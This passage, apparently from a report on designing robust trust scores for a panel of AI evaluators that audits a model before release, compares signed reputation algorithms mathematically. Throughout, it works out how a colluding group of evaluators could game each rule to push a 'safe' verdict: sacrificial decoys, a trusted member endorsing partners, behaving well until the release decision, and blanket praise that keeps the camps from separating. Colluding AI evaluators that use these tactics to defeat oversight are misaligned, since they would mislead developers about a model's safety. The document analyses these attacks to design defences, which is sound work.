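Borgs and colleagues object that one-step distrust comes "too late". For example, suppose P splits its endorsement equally between Q and R, Q denounces R, and R endorses S. Trust spreads first, so Q and R get ½ each, and R passes its ½ on to S. Q's denunciation then cancels R's score, but S keeps its ½ even though R was its only endorser.

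A colluding group can use this delay to protect most of its members. Suppose trust starts from honest seeds, and the 5% of honest endorsement all goes to one colluder that does accurate work. Other honest evaluators catch this colluder and denounce it strongly enough to reduce its score to zero. Its 19 partners, which no honest evaluator has rated, still hold 22% of the remaining weight.

Under full propagation, mutual endorsement can multiply distrust of a group, whereas under EigenTrust it multiplies trust in the group. Suppose honest evaluators put 90% of their single unit into endorsing one another and 10% into denouncing colluders. If the colluders endorse only each other, they pass this distrust around the group, and with a 15% restart it builds up to 6.7 times its initial amount.

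The colluders can avoid this by denouncing some of their own members. Let ten of them act as decoys, whose poor work attracts all the honest denunciations. The decoys spend their whole unit denouncing the other ten colluders, and those ten endorse one another. With a 15% restart to honest seeds, the total scores of the honest evaluators (h), the decoys (d) and the other ten colluders (b) settle at

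h = 0.85 × 0.9h + 0.15 = 0.64

d = 0.85 × (−0.1h) = −0.054

b = 0.85 × (−d + b) = 0.31

A denunciation from a distrusted decoy counts as a recommendation, and the colluders' endorsements of one another then multiply the trust it creates. The ten colluders end up with 0.31 of the 0.95 units of positive trust, or about a third, although they are a tenth of the panel. This happens even though the honest evaluators endorsed no colluder and were right about every decoy. With the same edges, the colluders would get nothing under trust only or one-step distrust, because no trust would reach them. Borgs and colleagues prevent this by setting negative scores to zero, so that a distrusted evaluator's opinions have no effect.

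## Giving distrusted evaluators no say

Borgs and colleagues designed their rule of resetting negative scores to zero for a person who wants a recommendation, for example about a doctor. Some of this person's friends have seen the doctor and have an opinion, while the others can ask their own friends. Borgs and colleagues call the person who wants the recommendation the "source" and those with an opinion "voters".

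### The clipped trust rule

The source has a trust score of 1. To score any other node, the rule multiplies each incoming edge by the trust score of the node that gave it, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with zero:

t_u = max(0, Σ_v t_v w_vu)

Here w_vu is the weight v places on u, positive for an endorsement and negative for a denunciation. The absolute values of a node's outgoing weights sum to at most 1, so a denunciation uses up weight that could have gone to an endorsement. The recommendation is positive if the positive voters hold more total trust than the negative ones, and negative if they hold less.

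The clipped rule solves the problem of distrust that takes effect too late. In the earlier example, Q's denunciation took effect only after R had passed its ½ to S. Under the clipped rule, R's score is ½ − ½ = 0, so R has nothing to pass on and S also gets zero. Of the four kinds of two-edge chain, only the two that begin with an endorsement affect the evaluator at the end, so being trusted or distrusted by a distrusted evaluator makes no difference to a score.

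Borgs and colleagues consider three kinds of people whom a user might distrust: self-serving people such as spammers, careless but influential people, and people with opposite preferences, as in two-party politics. Ignoring the first two kinds makes sense, but ignoring the third wastes information, because the opposite of their advice would be a useful guide. Similarly, an evaluator that is right on only 30% of yes-or-no items should ideally get a negative weight, but the clipped rule never gives a weight below zero. Borgs and colleagues accept this loss of information to protect against self-serving people.

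TrustFlow, Seliuchenko's ranking of software agents, also replaces negative scores with zero after each round. But its proof that the scores converge requires denunciations to count for less than a fifth as much as endorsements, because TrustFlow gives the two separate budgets. With a shared budget, denunciations can count as much as endorsements.

### Why there is only one answer

Scores that depend on one another may not be unique. Suppose the source gives half its trust to X and half to Y, and each uses all its weight to distrust the other. Any two scores that add up to ½ then satisfy the equation, such as 0.5 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.3. This doesn't affect the recommendation, because X and Y have placed no weight on a voter. Borgs and colleagues prove that the voters' scores are always unique. If X and Y each move a tenth of their weight to a voter, the scores of X and Y become unique too,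 at 0.5/1.9, or about 0.26 each.

The general proof removes or merges nodes one at a time. A shorter argument works if every evaluator places at least a fifth of its weight on voters. Suppose two different sets of scores both satisfied the equation, and the gaps between them were added up over all evaluators. Each evaluator passes at most 80% of its gap on to other evaluators, and replacing negative scores with zero never widens a gap. The total gap would therefore be at most 80% of itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

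The same argument shows that a developer can solve the equation by starting from any scores and applying it repeatedly, since the error shrinks by at least a fifth each round. Earlier, one denunciation among the three evaluators A, B and C made their scores swing back and forth forever. If each of them moves a fifth of its weight to a voter, and the source trusts all three equally, their scores settle at 46%, 20% and 34% of the total.

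Borgs and colleagues also give an exact method, a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. It requires each score to be at least zero and at least as large as the trust flowing in, and then pushes the scores down as far as they will go:

minimise Σ_u x_u (t_u − Σ_v t_v w_vu)

The factors x_u are needed because lowering one node's score can widen the gap between score and inflow at the nodes it endorses. Each x_u is the average number of steps a walk from u takes before it stops, with the absolute weights used as probabilities. Lowering an excessive score at u by one unit then reduces the sum by x_u at that node and raises it by at most x_u − 1 elsewhere, so removing the excess always lowers the sum.

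### Six axioms

Borgs and colleagues justify the rule with six axioms, or properties that a recommendation should have:

1. Several edges from one node to another add up, so an endorsement and a denunciation of equal weight cancel.
2. Some parts of the network make no difference: edges into the source, edges out of voters, nodes with no path to a voter, and nodes that no chain of endorsements connects to the source.
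3. An endorsement and a denunciation of the same node, even from different people, cancel if they pass a test. The recommendation must be the same whether someone deletes both edges, moves both to a new voter on either side, or moves them there with their signs swapped.
4. If x endorses u and u endorses v, a direct endorsement from x to v can replace that route, with a weight equal to the product of the two. This applies only if nobody denounces u.
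5. Endorsing oneself makes no difference. Deleting the edge and scaling up the node's other edges to fill the gap leaves the recommendation unchanged.
6. If the source endorses voters directly and there are no other edges, the weighted majority wins.

Borgs and colleagues prove that the clipped rule is the only one that satisfies all six axioms. The proof doesn't show that the resulting weights are accurate, and the paper reports no experiments.

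The second axiom provides most of the protection against manipulation, because it removes anyone whom no trusted person endorses. Co-citation infers trust between people who endorse the same others. Borgs and colleagues left it out because it would let a completely distrusted person influence the result. The fifth axiom would also have helped in the EigenBench calculation, where a single greenbeard gained most of the trust by voting for its own answers.

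### Reports as voters in the example panel

In the doctor example, people either have an opinion or ask others. An evaluator in the example panel does both, since it reports on the model and judges its colleagues. The developer can handle this by adding a separate node for each report and having each evaluator place part of its weight on its own report. The report nodes are the voters, and each report's weight in the final vote is the trust that reaches it.

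Suppose that trust starts at honest evaluators and that the two groups divide their weight like this:

| Weight placed on | Honest evaluator | Colluder |
|---|---|---|
| Its own report | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Endorsing honest evaluators | 0.72 | 0 |
| Endorsing colluders | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Denouncing colluders | 0.03 | 0 |

If honest evaluators spread their endorsements and denunciations evenly over the 20 colluders, it is enough to follow the honest evaluators' total trust, h, and the colluders' total trust, c:

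h = 1 + 0.72h, so h = 1/0.28 = 3.57

c = (0.05 − 0.03)h + 0.80c, so c = 0.02h/0.20 = 0.36

These totals add up to more than 1 because the same trust passes through several evaluators before it reaches a report. A fifth of each total goes to reports, which gives 0.714 to the honest reports and 0.071 to the colluders' reports. The colluders therefore get 9% of the final vote.

If e is the weight that honest evaluators place on endorsing colluders and d is the weight they place on denouncing them, the colluders' share is

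(e − d) / (0.20 + e − d)

Without the denunciations, the colluders' share would be 0.05/0.25, or 20%. EigenTrust would give the same result with a 20% restart to honest seeds, so the whole improvement over EigenTrust comes from the denunciations. Once d reaches 0.05, the colluders get nothing. Under one-step distrust, by contrast, honest evaluators had to direct a third of their separate denunciation budget at the group, even when trust started from honest seeds. This was because the colluders had already inflated their scores by endorsing each other.

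The developer needs to identify only one of the 80 honest evaluators. Starting trust at that evaluator alone gives the same totals, as long as the others divide their weight as in the table. But if the developer can't identify any and starts trust equally at all 100, the colluders get 31% of the vote, more than they would get under an equal vote. To reduce their share to zero, honest evaluators would then have to place 0.15 of their weight on denouncing colluders, taken from their endorsements of one another.

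### When mutual endorsement fails

Let x be the trust that reaches the colluders from outside, after subtracting denunciations. Suppose they place a share r of their weight on their own reports and the rest on one another. Then

c = x + (1 − r)c, so c = x/r

and their reports receive r × c = x. The share r cancels out, so the colluders' reports get the same weight however much the colluders endorse one another:

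| How colluders use their weight | Their total trust score | Their share of the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 on their own reports, 0.80 on one another | 0.36 | 9% |
| All on their own reports | 0.07 | 9% |
| 0.20 on their own reports, 0.80 on honest evaluators | 0.08 | 2% |

Colluders who endorse one another get trust scores five times as high as they would by placing all their weight on their own reports, but they get no more influence over the vote. They gain only by not passing trust back to honest evaluators, which they can do just as well without endorsing one another.

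This protection depends on the developer counting the trust that reaches the reports. If the developer used the evaluators' trust scores as weights instead, colluders could inflate their scores by lowering r, the share of their weight they put on their own reports. At r = 0.02, their total score would be 0.071/0.02 = 3.57, as much as that of all 80 honest evaluators together.

If x is zero or negative, c is zero for any r. The same holds when honest evaluators treat colluders differently from one another. Among the colluders whose final scores are positive, endorsements move trust around inside the group, so no more trust can leave the group than enters it. If every colluder receives at least as much denunciation as endorsement from outside the group, no trust enters, and the group has no say however its members endorse one another.

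Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, had made a similar argument for endorsements alone. In their system, a walker starts at the source and follows endorsements until it reaches a voter, whose vote ends the walk. Colluders can't influence the walk before it reaches them. Once it does, the best they can do is end it with their own vote, so false edges and fake members gain them nothing. Andersen and colleagues point out that PageRank lacks this property even when every restart returns to the source. Its walker continues after visiting a voter, so the voter may gain by changing its endorsements.

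Mutual endorsement also had limited effects in Seliuchenko's tests of TrustFlow on 50 agents, although TrustFlow doesn't end its walks at a vote. A ring of five agents that endorsed one another with 75 strong edges did not reduce search accuracy. The most effective attack used two agents that gave each other 40 edges and spammed four others in their own field. This lowered accuracy from 78% to 74%, and flagging the two agents reversed their gains.

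### A well-behaved member

Denunciations cancel misplaced endorsements only if both fall on the same evaluators. Suppose honest evaluators place their 0.05 of endorsement on ten of the colluders and their 0.03 of denunciation on the other ten. The denounced colluders get no endorsement from outside the group, but the endorsed ones keep the full 0.05, so the group gets 20% of the vote, the same share it would get without any denunciations.

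A group can bring this about deliberately by having one member, D, do accurate work. Suppose D receives all the misplaced endorsement and the denunciations fall evenly on its 19 partners. If D puts all its weight on its own report and votes "safe", the group gets the full 20%. But that vote damages D's record if the model later proves unsafe.

D can avoid that by reporting "unsafe", placing almost no weight on its report, and endorsing its partners. If it endorses all 19 equally, the denunciations against them cancel 0.03 of the 0.05, and the group gets 9%. If D endorses only one partner, just a nineteenth of the denunciation applies, and that partner's "safe" vote gets 19%. This is nearly all the voting weight D earned, and D still keeps a good record.

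The clipped rule can't prevent this, because nobody distrusts D. Honest evaluators would have to notice whom D endorses and denounce D for it, or the developer would have to keep separate scores for trust in work and trust in opinions. Seliuchenko tested a chain in which a malicious agent endorsed a clean agent, which endorsed a popular one. The malicious agent gained nothing, because trust flows only from the endorser to the endorsed. Here the clean agent, D, endorses the bad one, so trust does reach it.

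If the whole group behaves well until the release decision, honest evaluators have no reason to denounce any of its members. Suppose honest evaluators give 0.20 of their weight to their own reports and spread the other 0.80 evenly over the panel. The 20 colluders then receive 0.16 and get 0.16/0.36, or 44%, of the vote. If a group of k colluders receives k% of honest endorsement in this way, the smallest group that can flip the verdict has 26 members when honest evaluators make no mistakes, 16 when 20% of honest reports are wrong, and 8 when 35% are. Under an equal vote, the smallest groups have 51, 38 and 24 members.

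*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in debates between language models, where several agents answer the same question and a final step combines their answers. Its "on-off" attackers answer honestly until they have a good reputation, then attack on every later task. In one illustration, three such attackers can outvote seven honest agents on a geometry problem if they have accumulated enough weight.

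MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's past reputation based on its current answer. It checks how well the answer agrees with the others, has a small language model assess the content, and looks for signs of manipulation. It also caps the combined weight of agents built on the same model. On a set of mathematics problems, MiniRep averaged 62.0% accuracy under seven kinds of attack, while the best of seven other methods, including EigenTrust, reached 54.4%. This average doesn't show how much MiniRep helps against on-off attackers. Checking the current answer is also easier for a mathematics problem than for a release decision, where each report summarises thousands of test runs.

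### Colluders that denounce honest evaluators

Colluders that hold some trust can also use it against honest evaluators. The group in the example panel receives about 0.07 units of trust, and the average honest evaluator has a score of 0.045. If the colluders use all their trust to denounce honest evaluators, they can silence one of the 80 and reduce the score of a second by more than half. Under one-step distrust they could cancel the scores of 50, though in that example trust also started at the colluders and denunciations didn't use up weight.

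The colluders would still do better to vote than to denounce honest evaluators. Taking one unit of trust from an honest evaluator removes at most one unit from the "unsafe" side, because each unit of trust reaches the reports only once, while a unit placed on a colluder's own report always adds one unit to the "safe" side. "Unsafe" leads by 0.667 to 0 if the colluders spread their denunciations over all the honest evaluators and cast no vote, and by a smaller margin, 0.714 to 0.071, if they vote instead.

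This result doesn't depend on the panel's numbers. Under the clipped rule, colluders trying to flip one verdict can never narrow the margin more by denouncing than by placing all their weight on their own reports. This holds even if they denounce the evaluators that denounced them, because doing so restores at most as much trust as it uses.

Malicious denunciation is a greater threat when a group wants to silence a particular evaluator, perhaps the only one that has tested the model for a dangerous ability. It also grows more powerful as the group gains trust. The patient colluders that receive 0.16 of honest weight could silence 11 of the 80 honest evaluators. To discourage unsupported accusations, TrustFlow weights each flag by the reporter's reputation and counts a flag backed by a cryptographically signed response six times as much as one without.

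### A walker that remembers warnings

PageTrust, an earlier extension of PageRank, gives the random walker a list of nodes to avoid. De Kerchove and Van Dooren (2008), in *The PageTrust algorithm*, proposed it for ranking web pages. The walker repeats three steps:

1. It follows a randomly chosen endorsement from its current node or, with a fixed probability, restarts at a random node.
2. If the new node is on its list, it leaves the graph.
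3. Otherwise, it adds to its list every node that the new node denounces.

A node's trust score is its share of the walkers that remain. There are too many possible lists to track, so the algorithm records only the proportion of walkers at each node that carry a warning against every other node. If a proportion p of the walkers arriving at a node carry a warning against it, a share (1 − p)^β of them stay, where β is a parameter called the "degree of conviction". When β is 0, warnings have no effect and the result is PageRank, but when β is very large, one warned walker makes all the others leave.

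In an example by de Kerchove and Van Dooren, node 1 denounces node 4, and walkers have a 10% chance of restarting at each step and forget their lists when they do:

| Node | β = 0 (PageRank) | β = 1 | β = 2 | Very large β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

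Nobody denounced node 5, but it falls too because it depends on trust from node 4. If walkers keep their lists when they restart, node 4 drops to zero even with β at 1.

In this example, one node with an ordinary score can reduce another's to zero. Denouncing also doesn't weaken the node's endorsements, because PageTrust divides a node's weight among its endorsements only. Under the clipped rule, by contrast, an evaluator can never take away more trust than it has, and it has to give up endorsements to take any away.

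De Kerchove and Van Dooren discuss two ways to abuse denunciations. A node might denounce another that leads walkers away from it, to make them return. This fails because warned walkers leave the graph. A node might also denounce a competitor to push it down the ranking. As a defence, they suggest treating every denunciation as mutual, so that the accuser is also denounced. In a network of six nodes where nodes 1 and 3 denounce each other, node 1's score falls from 0.09 to 0.04 with β at 1 and to 0.01 with β at 2, while node 3 stays at 0.17 or 0.18.

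That would deter an honest accuser in node 1's position as much as a malicious one. An evaluator that correctly denounced all 20 colluders would receive 20 denunciations in return. This is a poor defence for an auditing panel, because the developer wants honest evaluators to report misconduct.

Clearing the lists at each restart protects honest evaluators without this drawback. A walker then carries a colluder's warnings only if it has visited that colluder since its last restart. If the colluders endorse only one another, such a walker can't reach an honest evaluator before its next restart clears the warnings.

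### Convergence and the order of visits

De Kerchove and Van Dooren found that PageTrust's scores settled in their experiments, but they had no proof that this always happens. Proving it is difficult because the scores and the walkers' lists affect each other. *Ranking Large Networks*, De Kerchove d'Exaerde's doctoral thesis (2009), proves that a modified version has a unique set of final scores. In that version, a walker clears its list whenever it restarts. If it is about to enter a forbidden node, it clears the list and jumps elsewhere instead of leaving the graph.

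Calculating these scores exactly is impractical for large networks because the number of possible lists can grow exponentially. The thesis therefore also gives a simplified calculation, which treats warnings against different nodes as independent and converges at a steady rate. On 1,000 random networks of 50 nodes, most of its scores were within 10% of the exact ones.

De Kerchove d'Exaerde also tested the simplified version on about 38,000 Epinions members with β set to 10. Members with one denunciation ranked on average 248 places lower than under PageRank, a small change in a list of that length. Some members rose despite denunciations, because walkers rarely visited their accusers or the accusers were far from them in the network.

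Borgs and colleagues object that PageTrust depends strongly on the order in which the walker visits nodes. Suppose the source divides its trust equally between P and Q, P endorses X, and Q uses all its weight to denounce X. A walker can reach X only through P, so it never picks up Q's warning, and X receives the half of the trust that P passes on. If the source instead endorses only Q, and Q endorses P as well as denouncing X, every walker picks up the warning before reaching X, and X receives nothing. The clipped rule gives X zero in both cases, assuming Q splits its weight equally between P and X in the second.

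According to the thesis, the order of visits matters even more when walkers never clear their lists. If two nodes denounce each other, a walker that visits one of them first will avoid the other forever, so the final scores depend on where the walkers start. Even if walkers do clear their lists, a colluding group could benefit by seeking endorsements from honest evaluators that its critics don't endorse, because many walkers would then reach the group without having visited a critic.

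## Separating evaluators into camps with eigenvectors and reliability scores

The rules so far pass trust along edges from one evaluator to the next. A developer can also use all the signs at once to find which evaluators side with each other. If colluders praise one another and honest evaluators denounce them, the panel should split into two opposing camps, and the developer could ignore one.

### Triangles and camps

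Structural balance theory, which predicts that an enemy's enemy is a friend, also gives the conditions under which evaluators split cleanly into camps. It assumes that trust and distrust are mutual, so each edge has one sign. A triangle of evaluators is balanced if it has an even number of negative edges, which means either three friends or two friends with a common enemy. If every pair has an edge and every triangle is balanced, the evaluators form at most two camps, with only positive edges inside each camp and only negative edges between them.

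To see why, pick any evaluator P and put P and its friends in one camp and its enemies in the other. Two friends of P must be friends with each other, or their triangle with P would have exactly one negative edge. Two enemies of P must also be friends, or the triangle would have three negative edges. A friend and an enemy of P must be enemies, or the triangle would have only one.

When some pairs have no edge, the same rule has to cover longer loops. Tang and colleagues cite a 1953 proof that a signed graph splits into two such camps exactly when every loop has an even number of negative edges. Three mutually hostile camps break this rule, since a triangle with one member from each has three negative edges. A later version of the theory allows any number of camps and requires only that no loop has exactly one negative edge. Traag, Nesterov and Van Dooren note in *Exponential Ranking* that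 triangles of three enemies are more common in real networks than balance theory predicts. A panel with two rival colluding groups could contain many such triangles.

### How the leading eigenvector finds the camps

Real ratings contain mistakes, so almost no panel is perfectly balanced. Even so, the leading eigenvector of the signed table (the one with the largest eigenvalue) can often be used to separate the camps.

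Start with a perfectly balanced version of the example panel. Let A be the table of signs, and count each evaluator as endorsing itself. Give each honest evaluator a score s of +1 and each colluder −1. Then A_ij = s_i s_j, because two evaluators endorse each other exactly when their scores have the same sign. Multiplying the table by the scores gives

Σ_j A_ij s_j = s_i Σ_j s_j² = 100 s_i

so s is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100, and the signs of its entries show who belongs to which camp.

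With imperfect ratings, the leading eigenvector is the best compromise among the signs, in the sense that it maximises Σ A_ij x_i x_j over all lists of scores x with Σ x_i² = 1. An endorsement adds to this sum if the two evaluators' scores have the same sign, and a denunciation adds to it if they have opposite signs. The panel has 4,950 pairs, so scattered mistakes largely cancel out. If 40% of the signs were wrong at random, the average edge would shrink from ±1 to ±0.2 and the eigenvalue from 100 to about 20, but the leading eigenvector of the average table would still be s.

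### How a united minority takes over

Colluders, however, make no mistakes about whom to endorse. Suppose honest evaluators' edges to one another are right 60% of the time, for an average sign of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while colluders always endorse one another. Let b be the average sign between the two groups. In the table of average signs, all honest evaluators have the same score h and all colluders have the same score c, so

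λh = 80 × 0.2h + 20bc = 16h + 20bc

λc = 80bh + 20c

If b is 0, the two groups have nothing to do with each other. The honest group has an eigenvalue of 16 and the colluding group has 20. The larger one wins, so the leading eigenvector gives all the weight to the colluders and none to the 80 honest evaluators. Other values of b lead to these results:

| Average sign between groups | Score of an honest evaluator | Score of a colluder | Colluders' share of the weight |
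|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1 | 2.56 | 39% |
| +0.1 | 1 | 3.24 | 45% |
| +0.05 | 1 | 4.83 | 55% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| −0.2 | 1 | −2.56 | The camps separate |

When b is +0.2, honest evaluators are fully deceived and rate colluders as highly as they rate one another. Each colluder then has about 2.6 times the weight of an honest evaluator. The colluders' advantage grows even further as honest evaluators become somewhat suspicious and b falls towards zero. Fewer endorsements then link the honest evaluators to the tightly knit colluders, so the honest evaluators' scores fall faster than the colluders' do.

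At −0.2, the camps separate correctly, but the developer still has to know which camp is honest. The developer should also set negative scores to zero rather than reverse the reports of the evaluators who have them. Colluders who expected a reversal could report "unsafe", and the reversal would turn their reports into votes for "safe" with 39% of the total weight.

Colluders can also stop the camps from separating by praising everyone. Suppose honest evaluators rate colluders at −0.2 on average, but each colluder rates every honest evaluator +1. If the developer averages the two ratings in each pair, b is (−0.2 + 1)/2 = +0.4, and the colluders get 36% of the weight. If the developer keeps the two directions separate, the leading eigenvector is no longer real-valued, as Guha and colleagues warned, and repeated multiplication never converges.

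When the signs between the groups average zero, k colluders take over once k exceeds a(100 − k), where a is the average sign among honest evaluators. The size they need depends on how often honest evaluators are right about one another:

| Honest edges that are right | Average sign | Smallest group that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 17 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 34 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 45 |

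A group of 16 would get nothing at 60%, while a group of 17 would get everything.

### What sampling noise changes

These results use average signs, but a real panel has only one sign for each pair. Even if the 1,600 signs between the groups average zero in the long run, their average in any one panel typically differs from zero by about 1/√1600, or 0.025. At +0.025, the colluders get 68% of the weight instead of 100%, so the jump between 16 and 17 colluders is less sharp in practice.

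Noise also puts some evaluators in the wrong camp. An honest evaluator's score is proportional to a weighted sum of its edges. When signs between the groups average −0.2, that sum has a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of about 14, so it is negative for roughly 3 of the 80 honest evaluators. The colluders' sums are about eight standard deviations from zero, because their edges to one another contain no noise.

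A table of random coin flips for 100 evaluators also has a large leading eigenvalue, nearly 2√100 = 20. This is as large as the colluders' eigenvalue, so a developer can't infer from an eigenvalue of 20 that a camp exists. By a standard result on random matrices, a camp is visible in the leading eigenvectors only if its eigenvalue in the average table is more than about 10, half the coin-flip value. The 80 honest evaluators reach this level if their edges are right about 56% of the time.

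### Camps in the answers themselves

The developer can apply the same method to evaluators' answers instead of their ratings of one another. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, studied classifiers that answer yes-or-no questions. For each pair they computed the covariance of the answers, which is positive if the two tend to say yes to the same questions. If yes and no are equally common and the classifiers err independently, the covariance is

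q_ij = (2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)

where π_i is the accuracy of classifier i, averaged over questions whose right answer is yes and questions whose right answer is no. A pair with accuracies of 90% and 60% has a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The leading eigenvector is proportional to 2π − 1, so it ranks the classifiers by accuracy without an answer key. Parisi and colleagues use its entries as voting weights and show that these approximate the optimal weights when accuracies are close to 50%.

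They also analysed a "cartel", whose members all try to give the same false list of answers. If the list is unrelated to the truth, the honest classifiers and the cartel have separate eigenvalues, as the two groups did with b at 0. Each group's eigenvalue is the sum of its members' (2π − 1)², with a cartel member's π measured against the false list. The leading eigenvector gives no weight to the group with the smaller eigenvalue. At an error rate of 35%, the 80 honest evaluators in the example panel would have an eigenvalue of 80 × 0.3² = 7.2, while 20 colluders who always followed the list would have an eigenvalue of 20. The honest evaluators would need to be more than 75% accurate to have the larger eigenvalue.

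In simulations with 100 classifiers and 600 questions, the eigenvector's weights gave nearly perfect answers even when 20% of the classifiers belonged to a cartel, and a majority vote did much worse. This is more encouraging than the calculation for the example panel, but the cartel's members must have followed their false list loosely. The honest classifiers' accuracies ranged from 30% to 80%, which gives 80 of them an eigenvalue of only about 7.5, so a cartel of 20 that followed its list exactly would have had an eigenvalue of 20 and won. Parisi and colleagues also found that every method fails once the cartel is large enough.

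Asking more questions reduces the noise, since the error in the eigenvector is proportional to 1/(λ√S), where λ is the eigenvalue and S is the number of questions. But it doesn't help against colluders that answer honestly until the release decision, because the covariances of their answers match those of accurate evaluators.

### Exponential ranking

Traag, Nesterov and Van Dooren proposed exponential ranking in 2010 to use negative edges without treating an enemy's enemy as a friend. Imagine choosing one evaluator at random to judge all the others, with more trusted evaluators more likely to be chosen. An evaluator's reputation r is the rating it can expect from that judge, and its trust score p is its chance of being the judge:

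r_i = Σ_j p_j A_ji

p_i = exp(r_i/μ) / Σ_k exp(r_k/μ)

The algorithm starts by giving every evaluator equal trust, then repeats the two steps. The parameter μ controls how strongly trust depends on reputation. When μ is very large, all evaluators get equal trust, and when it is close to zero, only those with the highest reputation get any. A distrusted evaluator can have a negative reputation, but its trust score stays positive, so the algorithm gives its opinions less weight but never reverses them.

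Traag and colleagues illustrate this with five nodes. Node a denounces d, and d is the only node that endorses e. They compare the trust scores with PageRank's, which leave out the denunciation:

| Share of trust | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 18% | 18% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| Exponential ranking, μ = 1 | 22% | 21% | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| Exponential ranking, μ = 1/5 | 38% | 18% | 38% | 3% | 3% |
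| Exponential ranking, μ = 1/8 | 42% | 14% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The scores converge to a single set of values if μ is more than half the difference between the largest and smallest possible edge weights. For weights of −1 and +1, that means μ above 1. Reputations then differ by at most 2, so the most trusted evaluator has at most e² (about 7.4) times the trust of the least trusted one.

In the example panel, this makes the method safe but weak. With μ at 1, the edge of the guarantee, the colluders get between 18% and 23% of the trust as b goes from −0.2 to +0.2, compared with 20% in an equal vote. Lowering μ to 1/5 gives one group most of the trust, but it can be either group. With b at 0, the colluders get 97%. With b at −0.2, the result depends on the starting trust, and the colluders get 5% if everyone starts with the same amount and 99% if they start with nearly all of it. Traag and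 colleagues prove convergence but don't test how well the scores identify bad members.

### Fairness and goodness

In 2016, Kumar, Spezzano and colleagues, in *Edge Weight Prediction in Weighted Signed Networks*, proposed giving each member two scores. Goodness g, from −1 to 1, is how much a member deserves trust. Fairness f, from 0 to 1, is how reliably it rates others. Each depends on the other:

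g(v) = average of f(u) × W(u, v) over everyone u who rated v

f(u) = 1 − ½ × average of |W(u, v) − g(v)| over everyone v whom u rated

W(u, v) is u's rating of v, from −1 to 1. The algorithm sets all fairness scores to 1, computes goodness scores, uses them to update fairness, and repeats. Kumar and colleagues prove that the scores always converge to a single solution and that the maximum possible error halves with each round. On a network of 5,881 members of the trading site Bitcoin-OTC, eight rounds were enough.

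The two scores, goodness and fairness, separate trust in a member's work from trust in its opinions. In a seven-member example, one member has a goodness of 0.87 but a fairness of 0.34, because others rate it highly while its own ratings are far from everyone else's.

Using goodness as the weight for reports, with negative scores set to zero, the example panel can compare three rules. Here b is the average sign in both directions between the groups:

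| Average sign between groups | Leading eigenvector | Exponential ranking, μ = 1 | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0% | 18% | 7% |
| 0 | 100% | 21% | 24% |
| +0.2 | 39% | 23% | 31% |

Goodness scores never give the colluders control of the panel in these cases, but the fairness scores contribute little to this protection. With b at 0, both groups have a fairness of about 0.51, because honest evaluators that are right only 60% of the time disagree with the consensus about as often as colluders do. The protection comes from averaging. The 20 colluders supply only a fifth of the ratings any evaluator receives, and rating one another highly doesn't give their ratings more weight.

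Kumar and colleagues tested the scores by hiding one rating at a time and predicting it from the rest. On Bitcoin-OTC, the product of the rater's fairness and the target's goodness had a correlation of 0.49 with the hidden ratings, compared with 0.17 for the signed eigenvector. But Kumar and colleagues computed the eigenvector's prediction by subtracting the target's score from the rater's, so a more trusted target got a lower predicted rating. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the eigenvector identifies trustworthy members. On a second site, Bitcoin-Alpha, the best predictor of member u's rating of member v by correlation was v's rating of u, at 0.47 compared with 0.41 for fairness and goodness. Members of that site often returned the ratings they received, a pattern that mutual endorsement would also produce.

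The same team showed that the predictions hold up when up to 90% of the ratings are missing, but this doesn't test resistance to deliberate attacks. *On Manipulating Weight Predictions in Signed Weighted Networks* (2023) studies how attackers could manipulate the predictions. An attacker could lower a member's goodness directly by rating it badly, or indirectly by rating other members to change the fairness of those who rated it.

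Under these formulas, indirect attacks have little effect in a dense network. In the example panel, where everyone rates everyone else, a colluder that changes its rating of one evaluator from +1 to −1 can lower that evaluator's goodness by at most 2/99, or about 0.02. Because each rater's fairness depends on 99 ratings, this changes the colluder's own fairness by at most about 0.01 and anyone else's by about 0.0001. A third evaluator's goodness then changes by roughly a hundredth as much as the target's. In a sparse network, where some members have given or received only two or three ratings, the indirect effect could be much larger.

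### Attacks on signed networks since 2022

In *Towards Secrecy-Aware Attacks Against Trust Prediction in Signed Social Networks*, Zhu, Michalak and colleagues (2022) attacked systems that predict the missing signs in a network. They assumed an attacker that knows the prediction method and can flip the sign of any edge used to train it. Their targets were the model by Leskovec and colleagues, which relies on counts of edges and triangles, and POLE, which compares members using signed random walks.

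They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen positive edge above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On Bitcoin-Alpha, flipping 10% of the signs lowered the AUC of the model by Leskovec and colleagues to 0.50, and flipping 5% lowered POLE's AUC to the same level.

That is a complete failure, but the attacker had powers that colluders in the example panel lack. The colluders submit 1,980 of the panel's 9,900 ratings, a larger share than Zhu and colleagues needed to flip, but they can't change honest evaluators' ratings of one another. The attacks also unbalanced many triangles, so a detector that measured a graph's balance could usually tell attacked graphs from clean ones. But an attacker that tried to preserve the balance could often evade the detector and do almost as much damage.

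*TrustGuard* tested a defence in 2023 based on a graph neural network, which learns a profile of each member from its neighbours and gives less weight to edges between members with dissimilar profiles. In the tests, attackers targeted selected members of Bitcoin-OTC and Bitcoin-Alpha, giving each target as many false ratings as it already had edges. False denunciations did more damage than false praise, probably because about nine in ten genuine ratings were positive, so extra praise changed little. The defence improved predictions by 6.9% against coordinated denunciation and 4.8% against coordinated praise, on a measure that corrects for the shortage of negative edges. These gains are modest, and similarity would be a weak test for colluders who praise one another, because colluders who rate the same people in the same way tend to have similar profiles.

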